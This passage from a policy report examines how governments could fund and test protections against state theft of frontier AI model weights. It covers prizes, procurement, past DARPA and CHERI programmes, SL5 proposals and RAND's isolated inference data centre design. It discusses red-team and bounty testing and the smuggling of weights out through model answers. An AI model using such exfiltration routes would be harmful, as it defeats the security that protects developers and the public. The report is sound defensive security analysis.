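| Liability | The company that suffers the theft | No public payment; the company pays after a proven failure | Nobody detects the theft |
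| Safe harbour | The company until it qualifies, then partly those a theft would harm | No public payment; verified practice brings legal protection | The required practice falls behind attackers |
| Access to export markets | The chipmaker | An export licence for chips with the feature | The government relaxes the controls anyway |

The *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Ted Lieu, would create a prize programme at NSF with cybersecurity as one of 16 categories. NSF would have to publish the targets, measures of success and validation methods in advance. Each winner would get at least $1 million, and some prizes could exceed $50 million. But the only challenge the bill requires is about cancer. The programme is meant to stimulate AI research, so it is unclear whether a tamper-resistant chip would qualify.

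Even $50 million would be too little for the project in the example, and competition increases the prize each company needs. Suppose two equally capable chipmakers enter and are equally likely to win if both succeed. Each then has a 42 per cent chance of the prize, which would have to be about $380 million to make entering worthwhile.

Prizes work better for small tasks with a clear test. CNAS suggests a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in the security features of current AI chips. A team could compete for it using equipment it already owns, and the organisers could check the result by repeating the attack. Google paid the Toronto researchers $600 for GPUBreach, so even a $100,000 prize would pay far more. The organisers would still need rules for disclosing a flaw that only new hardware can fix.

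Procurement is most promising where customers already care about security. Government and business customers tend to be more risk-averse than consumers, according to CNAS (2026). Gekker and colleagues report that some of these customers already require confidential computing, mostly to keep their own data from the AI provider. A trusted execution environment (TEE) does this and also protects weights from administrators. These customers have much less reason to pay for defences against a state trying to steal the provider's model.

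A government could buy that additional protection, but it may not buy enough chips to change what a manufacturer builds. If it bought 5,000 accelerators and had to cover the whole $266 million itself, it would pay about $53,000 extra per chip. A manufacturer might also make a special government version and leave its main product unchanged. Governments could avoid both problems by applying the requirement to the cloud services they use, since those run on a provider's wider fleet.

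Companies can learn from standards what such buyers will ask for. IAPS proposes a standard for AI data centres that starts with current best practice and later adds protection against states. Governments could base their purchasing and export requirements on it, and companies could use it to show investors and insurers how secure they are. The first version would mostly help buyers recognise existing protections. To encourage research, the government would have to publish the later requirements early enough for chipmakers to respond before their freeze dates.

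Liability would make the developer bear more of the harm from a theft. In the Gordon and Loeb example, doubling the developer's own loss from $10 billion to $20 billion raises its optimal spending on protection from $216 million to $347 million. But a company is unlikely to be sued over a theft that nobody detects. Gekker and colleagues suggest clarifying liability or offering a safe harbour to companies verified to follow best practice. A safe harbour gives companies a reason to seek verification even if thefts go undetected, though they may have no reason to improve security further once verified.

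Access to foreign markets might persuade chipmakers more than any of these, because export controls cost them a lot of revenue. CNAS proposes that the US Commerce Department promise to relax controls for lower-risk customers in China, or not to extend them to new countries, if chipmakers add specified security features. This wouldn't require public money. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, makes a similar argument and predicts that companies would compete to add protections.

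This trade could work against protecting weights, because a state that has stolen a model needs chips to run it, and selling it more chips could make the theft more useful. The trade makes more sense for customers in allied or neutral countries, or for chips that reliably prevent forbidden uses even when their owner attacks them. CNAS itself says the technology isn't yet robust enough for that.

### What software firms need

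Software companies can deliver a protection as an update, without waiting for new chips to be manufactured. Gekker and colleagues recommend working with the trusted execution environment (TEE) hardware already on sale and removing whatever stops companies from using it. They point to problems with attestation, key management, monitoring and responding to break-ins.

A common attestation format would save duplicate work. If ten AI and cloud companies use chips from four makers, and each company writes its own checks for each maker, they need 40 pieces of software. With a common format, each company and each maker would write one, for a total of 14. A chipmaker may still prefer its own format, because customers who have built tools around it will find it harder to switch to another maker. A government could pay for the common tools and then buy only from companies that support them.

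Frequent software updates make key management harder. The key server has to approve every update before any machine can use it. It must also stop accepting the old version, or an attacker could reload it and exploit a flaw that the update fixed. A company that releases five updates a week for four kinds of hardware would have to approve more than 1,000 combinations a year. It will want to automate the approvals, but then anyone who takes over the approval system can get the keys.

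Engineers also need to diagnose problems inside a TEE without reading the secrets it protects. Gekker and colleagues call for ways to monitor a TEE and investigate incidents without looking inside it. They also suggest reference designs for key management, meaning working examples that companies can adapt.

According to Gekker and colleagues, Microsoft is already working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential inference into production. Public money would add more by supporting parts that other companies can reuse. Small grants suit this work if they pay for maintenance as well as the first release, since an attestation checker that nobody updates soon becomes a weakness. A prize suits it poorly because the work is ongoing.

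Nevo's software proposals extend beyond TEEs. He wants the National Security Agency (NSA) to share its methods for auditing code with AI companies, whose software can run to billions of lines. He also wants DARPA to build on TRACTOR, its programme for automatically translating old C code into Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. He also proposes a programme to develop formal verification tools for frontier AI that companies could use without specialists. A company could adopt any of these one component at a time.

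The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes a consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry, to prototype and deploy technology for verifying AI systems and to coordinate hardware testbeds. Such a consortium could maintain attestation tools after a grant ends, if its members agree on who pays.

### How to design a partnership

Grants and purchase commitments let governments and companies work separately. Some protections need closer cooperation, because companies have the chips and models while governments have secure sites, counterintelligence and secret attack methods. RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* sets out four approaches, ranging from federal regulation requiring security standards to voluntary partnerships between government and industry.

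A separate RAND study, by Kotila and colleagues, looks at how the US government has structured its partnerships with industry. Gekker and colleagues, who list it as forthcoming, summarise the features that they consider relevant to AI security:

- shared objectives, such as preventing the theft of weights
- complementary abilities, with the government providing secure infrastructure and companies doing the research
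- shared costs and risks
- contracts that often last more than 20 years
- flexible agreements
- incentives such as protection of intellectual property and relief from regulation
- rules for running the partnership that both sides agree on

Intellectual property protection encourages a company to join a publicly funded project, but exclusive rights could stop its competitors from using the result, and wider use is one of the main reasons for public funding. A compromise would be to give the company exclusive rights for a short period and then require it to license the technology at a reasonable price. Relief from regulation makes little sense if the rules being relaxed are the ones that protect the weights.

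Twenty-year contracts suit buildings better than chips, because a data centre's walls, shielding and guards can serve many generations of hardware, while an accelerator could become obsolete before its contract ends. A partnership could have a long agreement for the site and separate, shorter contracts for the equipment. Nevo suggests that the government own the most secure facilities and have partners operate them, as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories.

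Gekker and colleagues doubt that older partnerships will transfer easily to AI. In those partnerships, the government was usually the main developer of the technology, so it could build in security requirements from the start. A few competing private companies control frontier AI, so a partnership with one of them would work best alongside a minimum requirement for all.

The paper also recommends settling in advance who decides on security standards, spending and operations. An independent auditor, perhaps answering to a joint board, would check both sides. Funding should last several years and continue through a change of administration, since the work would take at least five years, longer than a presidential term.

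The paper names RAND as an example of a neutral organisation that could bring the two sides together to write standards. Several of its authors work at RAND, so a government should use an open process to choose the organisation for this role.

### Would firms work for the test instead of for security?

Most pull instruments depend on a test, so they risk the "box-checking" that Gekker and colleagues warn of, in which organisations improve their scores without materially improving their defences. The purchase-commitment example shows how large this risk can be.

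An honest chipmaker in that example just breaks even. Suppose it instead spent $50 million on a sham feature that might pass the official test but wouldn't stop a state attacker. If the feature passed, the chipmaker would earn the promised payment, worth $200 million today, so the sham would make money on average if its chance of passing exceeded 25 per cent. If other customers trusted the certificate and bought the product, bringing in the usual $300 million, the chance would only have to exceed 10 per cent.

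The government could pay half in year 3 and hold back the rest until year 6, paying it only if expert attackers still couldn't break the feature. If the sham always failed by then, it would need a 44 per cent chance of passing the first test to be profitable, ignoring other customers. But the delay would raise the total promise needed for the honest chipmaker to break even from $266 million to about $304 million, and the government's expected cost from $146 million to about $160 million.

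The testers also have to be skilled enough to imitate the attackers. Gekker and colleagues say no commercial service can fully simulate an OC5 attacker, so a private certificate can't establish that a product meets SL5. They want government teams to attack AI companies' defences using what intelligence agencies know. A buyer who committed to purchasing SL5 hardware would therefore need such a team to test it before the first payment came due, and the team would need a way to report a failure without revealing secret methods.

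Other remedies deal with how companies behave between tests. Gekker and colleagues recommend continuously checking the systems that actually run. One model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations at least two inspectors full-time at each operating reactor site. Gekker and colleagues also suggest rotating the assessors, letting the government make spot checks, and keeping the auditing of a company separate from advising it, because an adviser who later audits the same company would be assessing their own work.

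Gekker and colleagues also call for research on whether different assessors reach the same result, and whether companies with high scores suffer fewer incidents. Researchers could easily study the first question by sending two teams to assess the same data centre. The second is much harder to study because there are few frontier developers and no publicly confirmed thefts of weights by a state. Researchers could instead have a new team of attackers try to steal a dummy model from companies with high and low scores, and compare how far the team gets at each.

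## What did earlier public programmes for secure hardware and software achieve?

Governments have paid for secure processors and software before, and most of the technology worked roughly as its designers promised, but companies were slow to sell it. CHERI, the best-documented case, first received public money in 2010, and chips that use it were still scarce in early 2026.

DARPA at least partly funded all five programmes discussed here. Many of the reported results come from DARPA or from people it paid, so they probably present the programmes favourably.

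### CHERI: a processor that checks every pointer

A program finds its data through memory addresses called pointers. Programmers still write many operating systems and drivers in C and C++, languages that let a faulty program follow a pointer past the end of the data it belongs to. If a faulty server sets aside 16 bytes for a user name and an attacker sends 100, the other 84 overwrite whatever comes next in memory. A skilled attacker can choose those bytes so that the server runs the attacker's code. The UK government cites research from Google and Microsoft that attributes 70 per cent of vulnerabilities to memory bugs.

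CHERI replaces each pointer with a "capability", which holds the address, the range of memory the program may access with it, and what it may do there. The processor checks every use, so it would stop the attacker's write at the 17th byte. Programs can't forge capabilities. Engineers can also use them to divide a program into compartments, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the others.

The University of Cambridge and SRI International, an American research institute, began the work in 2010 with DARPA's support. Arm, whose processor designs most phones use, joined them in 2014. The University of Cambridge's *Digital security by design* reports that the design took more than ten years and 150 researcher-years. It argues that a start-up could never bring the design to market because the whole industry would have to change.

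The British government set up Digital Security by Design in 2019 to break a stalemate in which chipmakers wouldn't build hardware that had no software, programmers wouldn't write software for hardware that didn't exist, and customers didn't know enough about the danger to ask for either. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funder, ran the programme until 2025. The government contributed £70 million at first and £13.5 million later. UKRI's *Digital security by design*, a summary page updated in June 2026, puts industry's contribution at £270 million.

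The apparent ratio of more than three pounds of private money to every public pound depends on which spending is counted. UKRI's *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025), by the consultancy RSM, breaks down the £238 million of private investment that UKRI had recognised by then. About £132 million was "aligned" investment, meaning companies' own spending on related work. Another £102 million was extra spending on the funded projects, mostly by Arm, and £4.4 million was the share of project costs that companies had pledged when they accepted their grants.

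| Private money counted | Amount | Per £1 of the original £70 million |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | £238 million | £3.40 |
| Spending on the funded projects only | About £107 million | £1.52 |
| Pledged project costs only | £4.4 million | £0.06 |

The top figure is a poor measure of what the public money caused. RSM had no comparison group, so it couldn't tell how much the companies would have spent anyway. The investors on UKRI's list include the CHERI Alliance, a trade association that receives government support. Counting the £30 million that other parts of the British government added would lower the top figure to about £2.40, and counting DARPA's earlier spending would lower it further. But several companies wouldn't disclose their investments, so the private total may be too low.

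The main technical result was Morello, a prototype processor and circuit board that Arm built with the Cambridge team. It was ready in January 2022, about three years after the government announced the programme, including a nine-month delay during the pandemic. Teams that moved existing software to CHERI had to change less than 0.1 per cent of the code. The evaluation puts the share of known memory flaws that CHERI mitigates at 70 per cent in one place and 100 per cent in another. The lower figure is probably a mistake, since 70 per cent is also the share of all vulnerabilities that involve memory.

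The British programme tested the technology mainly through trials by developers. Digital Catapult, which ran the trials, reports that 15 of the 51 participating companies found and fixed previously unknown problems in their own or other people's code. This is good evidence that the hardware catches real bugs, but it doesn't show how the hardware would stand up to a determined attacker. DARPA examined that question separately in its SSITH programme.

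Sales have been disappointing so far. The original plan was for Arm to include CHERI in one of its standard designs, from which it would spread to phones. RSM concluded that this is unlikely in the medium term, because updating the software would cost too much and nobody will do it unless a major supplier of phones or software asks for it. Changing even 0.1 per cent of 100 million lines of code means finding, changing and testing 100,000 lines.

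Another route to market began outside the programme in September 2022, when Microsoft announced CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for microcontrollers, the small processors in sensors, machines and medical devices. UKRI responded by paying lowRISC, a non-profit company, to develop test boards, one of which sells for about £340. Codasip, which designs processors for other companies to build, announced CHERI cores in October 2023, according to Watson (2024), who leads the Cambridge work. In July 2025 RSM still found no live product, although three firms planned to sell CHERI processors within months. The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption*, from early 2026, lists the limited availability of production chips among the most significant barriers to adoption.

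### HACMS: software that a red team couldn't break

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) aimed to stop attackers from taking over vehicles remotely by exploiting their software. It began in about 2012 and applied formal verification to drones and other vehicles. The available cost figures come from the trade press. Security Affairs' *seL4, Hack-proof DARPA-derived micro kernel goes open source tomorrow* estimates $60 million over four years, and Computerworld puts the main aircraft project at $18 million over four and a half years. There is no figure for matching private money.

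The aircraft team set out to verify only part of the software. It started with seL4, a small operating-system core that had already been mathematically proved correct, and used it to keep the parts of the software apart. The engineers rewrote only the code that mattered for security and left the rest in isolated partitions. Fisher calls this a "cyber-retrofit" in *Formal Methods at Scale*. The team proved that the system was memory-safe, that malformed or unauthenticated messages couldn't harm it, and that the vehicle would act on genuine messages. The team's tools then built the finished software automatically from the verified design (Cofer 2018).

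At the start of the programme, a red team took over the systems remotely. At the end, the red team tried again on a full-sized Boeing helicopter in flight with two test pilots on board. DARPA reports that the attack failed and that the pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew. Attackers with code already running in one partition could disrupt some subsystems but not the safe operation of the aircraft. In August 2021 DARPA took the team's small drone to DEF CON, a hacking conference, and invited the public to attack it. Gernot Heiser (2021), whose group had helped protect the drone, wrote that nobody succeeded.

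Anyone has been able to download seL4 since July 2014. DARPA later hired the aerospace company Rockwell Collins to apply the methods to US Navy programmes, according to Shephard Media's *Rockwell Collins selected for cybersecurity work*. DARPA (2025) says that parts of the government and of the defence and commercial industries now have the tools. That is weaker evidence of success than sales or a list of products, because an organisation can adopt a tool for one small component.

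### SSITH: 13,000 hours of public attacks

DARPA launched System Security Integration Through Hardware and Firmware (SSITH) in 2017 because software patches fix one flaw at a time and leave the underlying hardware weakness in place. It funded several teams to design processors that block whole classes of attack. CHERI's developers were among them, so SSITH overlaps with the British programme. SSITH covered hardware weaknesses that attackers exploit through software, but not attacks that involve opening the machine or measuring its radio emissions.

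From July to October 2020, DARPA paid rewards to anyone who could break the designs. Security Today's *DARPA’s First Bug Bounty Targets Hardware-based Security* (2020) lists SRI's design among the targets. Nearly 600 people spent more than 13,000 hours attacking them, and DARPA counted ten successes. Before the contest ended, the design teams fixed three of the flaws and DARPA verified the repairs. MeriTalk reports that seven of the ten flaws were critical and three were high severity.

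The rate of one success per 1,300 hours is hard to interpret without the same contest on ordinary processors. The effort was also small by the standards of a state. At 2,000 hours a year, 13,000 hours is 6.5 years of work for one person. An OC4 operation has 100 people working for a year, which is about 15 times as much work as the contest, and an OC5 operation has hundreds of times as much. The contest was a good way to find mistakes before production, but it couldn't show that a processor was safe from attack by a state.

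DARPA released its testing platform as open source in June 2021, so other designers can test their processors with it. SSITH's clearest route to commercial use is through CHERI, so it faces the same delays as CHERI.

### DPRIVE: faster computing on encrypted data

DARPA's DPRIVE programme paid four teams to design chips that would speed up fully homomorphic encryption, a very slow method of computing on encrypted data. MFG Robots reports that one team, led by the start-up Duality Technologies, received $14.5 million. Intel joined in March 2021 and presumably spent some of its own money, but it hasn't said how much.

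Intel showed a working chip, Heracles, in early 2026. Tom's Hardware gives its speed at encrypted arithmetic as 1,074 to 5,547 times that of a 24-core Intel Xeon server processor, depending on the operation. In a demonstration that checked an encrypted ballot record, the chip took microseconds and the server processor took milliseconds. These are Intel's own measurements, and both chips were working on encrypted data, so the figures don't show how encrypted computing on Heracles compares with ordinary computing.

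For AI, the gap between encrypted and ordinary computing is still large. Suppose encrypted computing on the Xeon is 100,000 times slower than ordinary computing. A chip that does the encrypted work 5,000 times faster would still be 20 times slower than the Xeon working unencrypted. If an AI accelerator is 100 times faster than the Xeon, the encrypted chip is 2,000 times slower than the accelerator, and an answer that now takes five seconds would take almost three hours. Results for single operations also leave out the time needed to move encrypted data, which takes up far more space than the original.

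The published results cover speed, so they don't show how well the chip resists attack. This matters less than it did for SSITH, because the encryption should protect the data even if someone reads everything on the chip. Heracles is still a prototype after about five years of work, according to Techstrong IT. Delay is the main thing that deters business customers, according to The Stack.

### The AI Cyber Challenge: paying for results

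DARPA has also used prizes. In its two-year AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, teams competed to build AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. DARPA allotted $23.9 million in prizes. Seven semifinalists received $2 million each, the top three finalists shared another $8.5 million, and $1.4 million was set aside for teams that could show their systems at work in critical infrastructure.

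In the final round, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, according to MeriTalk. They also found 18 real flaws and produced 11 usable repairs, all in Java programs. According to CyberScoop, they repaired none of the real flaws in C, the language of many drivers and much of the low-level software in a data centre. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so today's systems would probably do better.

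The challenge shows the strengths of prizes. Planted flaws gave the organisers a clear test that was easy to repeat, and four of the systems were free to download on the day the winners were announced. But only about 6 per cent of the money depended on anyone using the result. A prize for hardware would need to tie a much larger share of the money to use, because publishing a chip design doesn't get the chip into a data centre.

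### From first grant to product

The programmes differ greatly in how quickly outsiders could use the results.

| Programme | First public money | First result for outsiders | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHERI | 2010 | Processor core for chipmakers to license, 2023 | 13 years |
| HACMS | About 2012 | Open-source operating-system core, 2014 | About 2 years |
| SSITH | 2017 | Open-source testing platform, 2021 | 4 years |
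| DPRIVE | By 2021 | Intel's chip is still a prototype | 5 years so far |
| AI Cyber Challenge | 2023 | Open-source repair systems, 2025 | 2 years |

Only the CHERI core was a product that customers could buy, and it was a processor design, not a finished chip. The short times for HACMS and the AI Cyber Challenge understate how long the work would take from scratch, because the HACMS teams began with a verified operating-system core and the AI Cyber Challenge teams began with existing AI models.

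CHERI's 13 years consisted of nine years of mostly academic research, about three to build Morello, and almost two more before Codasip's announcement. The three years for Morello fall within leading firms' estimate of 18 months to four years for tamper resistance, but Arm started from a mature design and delivered only a prototype. A weight-security project that still needs a basic design would probably take longer.

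After Morello, the main obstacle was a lack of customers. The UK government's *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* found that in phone chips CHERI has to compete for space with features that consumers want more, and that each new design is slow and expensive to develop. Telecoms companies own a lot of expensive equipment and want a return on it before they replace it. Companies told UKRI that they expected to invest about £190 million more in bringing the technology to market, but only £5 million of that would come from firms based outside Britain. Apple, Google and Microsoft, which control the main operating systems, are all American.

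The UK government has continued to fund CHERI. A UK government (2025) tender notice describes the technology as commercially viable but underfunded by the private sector. The University of Cambridge reports that companies making CHERI chips can get up to £3 million of support. This is small compared with the £83.5 million for the original programme, and it came only after the plan to reach the market through Arm had stalled. If the government had sought a commitment from a phone maker in 2019 and learned that none would give one, it could have turned to microcontrollers years earlier.

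### What carries over to AI accelerators

The customer problem should be easier to solve for AI. A new security feature in a phone needs the cooperation of Arm, a chipmaker, an operating system developer and thousands of app developers. A few companies buy most AI accelerators and write much of the software that runs on them, so an agreement among perhaps half a dozen firms could create a market. Leading AI developers also know about the danger and already ask for trusted hardware, whereas RSM found that CHERI's supporters had trouble getting senior managers' attention.

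Market concentration has drawbacks too. A dominant supplier that can sell every chip it makes has little reason to give up space on the chip for a feature that doesn't increase speed. Its customers compete with one another on speed and cost, so they may not order the protection even if they want it. Phone makers treated CHERI in much the same way. Because there are only a few large buyers, they could place a coordinated order, but somebody would still have to organise it.

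Nearly all the private spending on the funded British projects came through the work on Morello, led by a company that had already collaborated with the researchers for five years. A programme for accelerators is unlikely to match the British ratio of private to public money without a similar commitment from a chipmaker. CAPcelerate, a Cambridge project that studied how to extend CHERI to systems with chips for AI and graphics, had no industrial partner, although seven of the nine projects in its group did.

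CHERI could still help to protect weights without changing the parts of an accelerator that do the arithmetic. The server that holds the encryption keys runs ordinary software, and so do the small control and security processors inside a GPU. Microcontroller versions of CHERI are about the right size for those processors. Using CHERI in these places would make it harder to steal weights through an unknown software flaw, but it would not protect against a bribed employee or a probe on the memory.

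The HACMS approach also suits a data centre, because engineers can verify the few components that control access to the weights and isolate the rest. However, they would need to prove that a gateway for model outputs limits what leaks out, whereas the helicopter team mainly had to prove that attackers could not take control. The data centre proofs would also need repairing far more often than proofs about a helicopter's software.

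None of these programmes produced a tamper-resistant chip that runs AI models at a useful speed. CHERI, HACMS and SSITH addressed software attacks, and DPRIVE's protection against someone with access to the chip is still far too slow for a large model. Their record is therefore more useful for estimating how long a working design takes to find customers than for judging whether a secure weight module can be built. Tests of such a module would also have to differ from DARPA's bounty, because hundreds of hackers can attack a processor's software over the internet, but an attack with probes and lasers requires a laboratory, and each attempt may destroy the chip.

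## What would a full programme contain, cost and take?

A full programme would pay for the missing tools, test them at a small pilot site and then build data centres that use them. The research would probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars and the data centres tens of billions. Estimates of the time needed range from no wait to at least five years, mostly because they are for different goals.

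### What the proposals contain

Nevo's sprint has the widest scope, covering hardware, software, staff, buildings and shared security operations. He wants the White House's National Security Council and science office to coordinate the defence, commerce and energy departments, the NSA, the National Science Foundation and others. He thinks each measure is worth taking on its own, so an agency could begin before the White House has organised the rest.

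Earlier sections described his hardware and software projects, such as testbeds and code audits. For staff, CISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency would develop background checks for people with access to sensitive systems. These checks may require exceptions to employment law, which have a precedent in nuclear regulation. For operations, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every three months, using previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' logins. Companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

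Nevo divides the construction work into three steps. CAISI and the defence and energy departments would first study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible and whether they could convert an existing building. One of those departments would then run small pilot sites for inference, but not for the main training of new models. It would use these sites to test components and train staff, and could also use them to protect a model found to be dangerous only after training. The third step would be to build full-size facilities.

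He also wants the Commerce Department to trace AI hardware from the factory to the data centre, including shipping routes, and suggests reserves, similar to the national petroleum reserve, for critical parts. Reserves make more sense for power and cooling equipment than for accelerators, which become obsolete within a few years.

IAPS proposes a smaller effort with no construction. NIST would write a security standard, and DARPA would hire the two programme managers mentioned earlier and make small, flexible awards. The Department of Homeland Security would collect reports of break-ins and near misses, and the Commerce Department would discourage the use of Chinese components. IAPS thinks now is a good time to act because companies are building data centres at a record rate and adding security later is harder and more expensive.

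The SL5 Task Force, a project of the US non-profit Institute for Security and Technology (IST), doesn't plan to build data centres either. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists the task force's planned results as a standard, a roadmap, prototypes and proposals for research partnerships with agencies such as DARPA. The draft standard covers the items that take longest to prepare, such as buildings and chips, but the developers would have to buy and build most of what it describes.

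| Proposal | What it would produce | Who would do the work | Cost | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevo | Tools in five areas, pilot sites, full-size facilities | Federal agencies with companies | Tens of billions of dollars for the facilities | A sprint of two to three years |
| IAPS | A standard, research, incident reports, safer supply chains | NIST, DARPA and two departments | No known total | No fixed date |
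| SL5 Task Force | A standard, a roadmap and prototypes | A non-profit, then AI developers | No known total | SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 |
| RAND | Secure sites for inference | Any organisation that needs one | No known total | Design can start now |

More recently, ARI (2026) proposed an industry-wide approach in which the government would designate AI as critical infrastructure, share more information with companies and fund more research on infrastructure security. The designation could make a budget easier to justify, but the government would still have to decide which of these projects to fund.

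### RAND's inference data centres

RAND's design starts with the few things the data centre must do and leaves out everything else, rather than adding controls to general-purpose equipment, as is usual. Comer and Young (2026) describe this method in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a presentation about protecting an AI data centre from a state. They listed each step in the centre's work, removed unnecessary steps and features, defined how the remaining parts must behave, and repeated the process. Comer works at RAND, and most of the resulting choices match the limits in RAND's published design.

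The first column below lists their choices. The other two columns give the likely effects.

| Design choice | Attack it makes harder | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Intermittent service that tolerates delays | Remote attacks that need a constant connection | Immediate answers |
| Fixed software and no networking | Break-ins over the internet and malicious updates | New features and quick fixes |
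| Custom equipment with one purpose | Exploiting functions that nobody needs | Cheap standard products |
| Few physical deliveries | Altered parts and smuggled devices | Fast repairs and upgrades |
| Very few people on site | Bribery and extortion | Staff who can solve unexpected problems |

The design that RAND published in August 2026 allows limited connections, only through one-way data diodes. A simple diode is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end, a receiver at the other and no equipment for sending anything back. A prompt could enter through one diode and pass through separate parts of the system that each do one job, and the answer would leave through another diode. Someone who smuggled in a malicious prompt would get no reply through the diode it entered by. Formal proofs would cover the rules for moving data between the parts.

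The model's answers still have to leave the site, so an attacker could try to hide pieces of the weights in them. This risk grows with the number of users. If 10,000 government analysts each received 5,000 words a day, at six bytes per word, the site would send out 300 megabytes a day. Even if an attacker controlled every byte, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about nine years, or about seven months with sixteenfold compression. For a consumer service with 100 million users and the same output per user, it would take eight hours without any compression.

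The centres therefore suit the limited uses RAND recommends them for. An intelligence agency could use one to analyse documents with a finished model, but a developer couldn't train its next model there or run a product that changes every week.

As with the secure weight module, a thief could still try to steal the copies at the site where the developer trained the model. Moving a dangerous model into a secure site, as Nevo suggests for emergencies, works only if nobody has stolen it already and the developer deletes every other copy or protects it equally well.

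### What would it cost?

Nevo's "tens of billions" appears to be the only public estimate for full-size SL5 facilities, and he doesn't break it down. Much of that money would buy accelerators, electricity supply and buildings that any large data centre needs. If a secure facility cost $30 billion and an ordinary one with the same computing power cost $24 billion, for example, security would account for $6 billion. A government that wanted the computing power anyway should count only the $6 billion as the price of protecting weights, but one with no other use for it would have to count the whole $30 billion.

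The sum is large for a research agency but less so for the industry. According to IAPS, the companies that build data centres plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in AI.

Research on the tools would be far cheaper. HACMS, DARPA's programme for software that attackers couldn't hijack, cost an estimated $60 million over four years. Five programmes of that size, one for each of Nevo's areas, would cost $300 million. If the chip feature worked, the purchase commitment in the earlier example would add $266 million. The total would be $566 million, about 2 per cent of the cost of a $30 billion facility. This estimate is rough, because HACMS produced software and new chips could cost much more.

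A pilot site would probably fall between the two. One with 1,000 accelerators, at an illustrative $50,000 each, would need $50 million worth of chips. It would also need a building, shielding, custom equipment and mathematical proofs, which for a first site could easily cost more than the chips. A pilot would replace these guesses with measured costs before anyone committed to a full-size facility.

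### Why the time estimates differ

Four estimates seem to contradict one another until they are matched to what each would deliver.

| Source | What would exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | One site that runs a finished model | Technology is ready today |
| Nevo | Tools for SL5, not necessarily in use | Two to three years after the start |
| SL5 Task Force | Developers able to switch to SL5 | 2028 or 2029, plus up to six months to switch |
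| Gekker and colleagues | Developers at SL5 | At least five years |

RAND's claim is about components, and RAND hasn't shown how long it would take to design, build and test a whole site. The claim also covers only inference, whereas the Task Force's draft covers the work of a whole AI company.

Thiergart and colleagues would put training, research and internal use on a network with no outside connections. The weights would stay in smaller isolated areas within it, where engineers may run only code that others have tested and signed. Researchers could experiment more freely elsewhere on the network. Every office with access to the network must be a hardened room without wireless devices and, wherever safety codes allow, without windows. At least two authorised people must always be present. A company would have to change its buildings, its hiring and the way its engineers write code, which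 takes much longer than installing equipment at one site.

Neither design covers a public chatbot. The Task Force's main case is a developer close to automating AI research, when it expects a model's value to come more from internal work than from customers. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) listed whether inference could continue at all at SL5 as an open question. RAND's design suggests that it can for a limited group of users. A company that also wants to sell the same model to millions of people would need less protected copies, and a thief would target those. It could keep its strongest model internal and sell a weaker one, but it would lose revenue.

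Some of the disagreement about time is real. If the Task Force's option exists by the end of 2029 and activation takes six months, developers could be at SL5 by mid-2030. Gekker and colleagues' five-year estimate implies a date at least 18 months later for a programme that starts in January 2027. The two estimates agree only if the five years began in March 2025, when the Task Force started work, and its workshops and draft standard count as the start of the programme.

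The availability of suitable accelerators could determine which date is closer. The Task Force wants accelerators that protect their own memory without relying on the host processor, but no supplier has publicly committed to delivering them by 2029. RAND's design depends less on such accelerators because it relies more on isolating the whole site.

Experts also disagree about method. Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to general-purpose systems "has limited upside", but the Task Force wrote its standard as additions to NIST's existing catalogue of controls, partly so that companies could adopt it easily. Thiergart agrees with RAND that simpler systems are easier to defend, and in her talk she asks what a radically simpler training system would look like. Nobody has built one, so it's unclear whether a company could simplify its research as much as RAND simplified inference.

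Overlapping groups of people made these estimates using their judgement, not records of finished projects. In May 2025 Thiergart said the Task Force's goal was three years or less, or by May 2028 at the latest. The March 2026 draft gives 2028 or 2029, so a funder should plan for the later dates.

### Developing the tools before deciding to use them

Nevo and the Task Force both argue for developing strong security tools now and deciding later whether to use them, which they call optionality. Strong security slows a company down, so it may be too early to require it everywhere. But the tools take years to develop, and a model could become critical to national security within months. If the tools already exist by then, a government or company can adopt them without waiting years.

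A made-up example shows what the option might be worth. Suppose the tools cost $1 billion and take four years to develop and six months to install. Suppose also that once a model becomes critical, there is a 10 per cent chance per year that a state steals it, and that the theft would cost society $100 billion. If work on the tools starts only then, the weights are exposed for four and a half years, and the chance of theft is about 38 per cent. Having the tools ready beforehand cuts the exposure to six months and the chance of theft to about 5 per cent.

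The option therefore saves about $33 billion if such a model appears, so spending $1 billion on the tools breaks even if the chance of one appearing is about 3 per cent. This assumes that the tools work perfectly and that the company installs them. If they stop only half the thefts and the company has a 20 per cent chance of installing them in time, the expected saving falls to $3.3 billion and the break-even chance rises to about 31 per cent.

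The Task Force's option costs more than Nevo's because it requires a shielded building, replacement accelerators and vetted staff as well as tools. A developer can't arrange all of this in six months, so it must do most of the work in advance. It must also maintain the option, since a protection designed for one generation of chips may not fit the next. Much of the money is therefore spent before the decision that the option is meant to postpone.

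Rapid progress in AI makes this problem worse. The Task Force's draft cites OpenAI, which expects automated researchers by 2028, and Anthropic's chief executive, who has said that AI may be one to two years from building its own successors. If they are right, SL5 would become possible under the Task Force's schedule at about the same time as the models it is meant to protect, and under Gekker and colleagues' schedule years after them. IST thinks that, without a change of course, automated AI research will probably come before SL5.

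These forecasts come from companies that benefit when people expect rapid progress, and they may prove too optimistic. If progress is slower, the option is more likely to be ready in time. But someone who believes the fast forecasts should want developers to order the buildings and chips now, rather than settle for an option that leaves them for later. Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview show that at least one developer has already treated a model as too dangerous for general release.

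### Would anyone use the tools?

Tools protect model weights only if developers install them, and CHERI shows that a working design can go many years without customers. The Task Force's draft lets each developer decide which of its models need SL5. A developer competing closely with others has a reason to set that threshold high or to postpone the switch to SL5.

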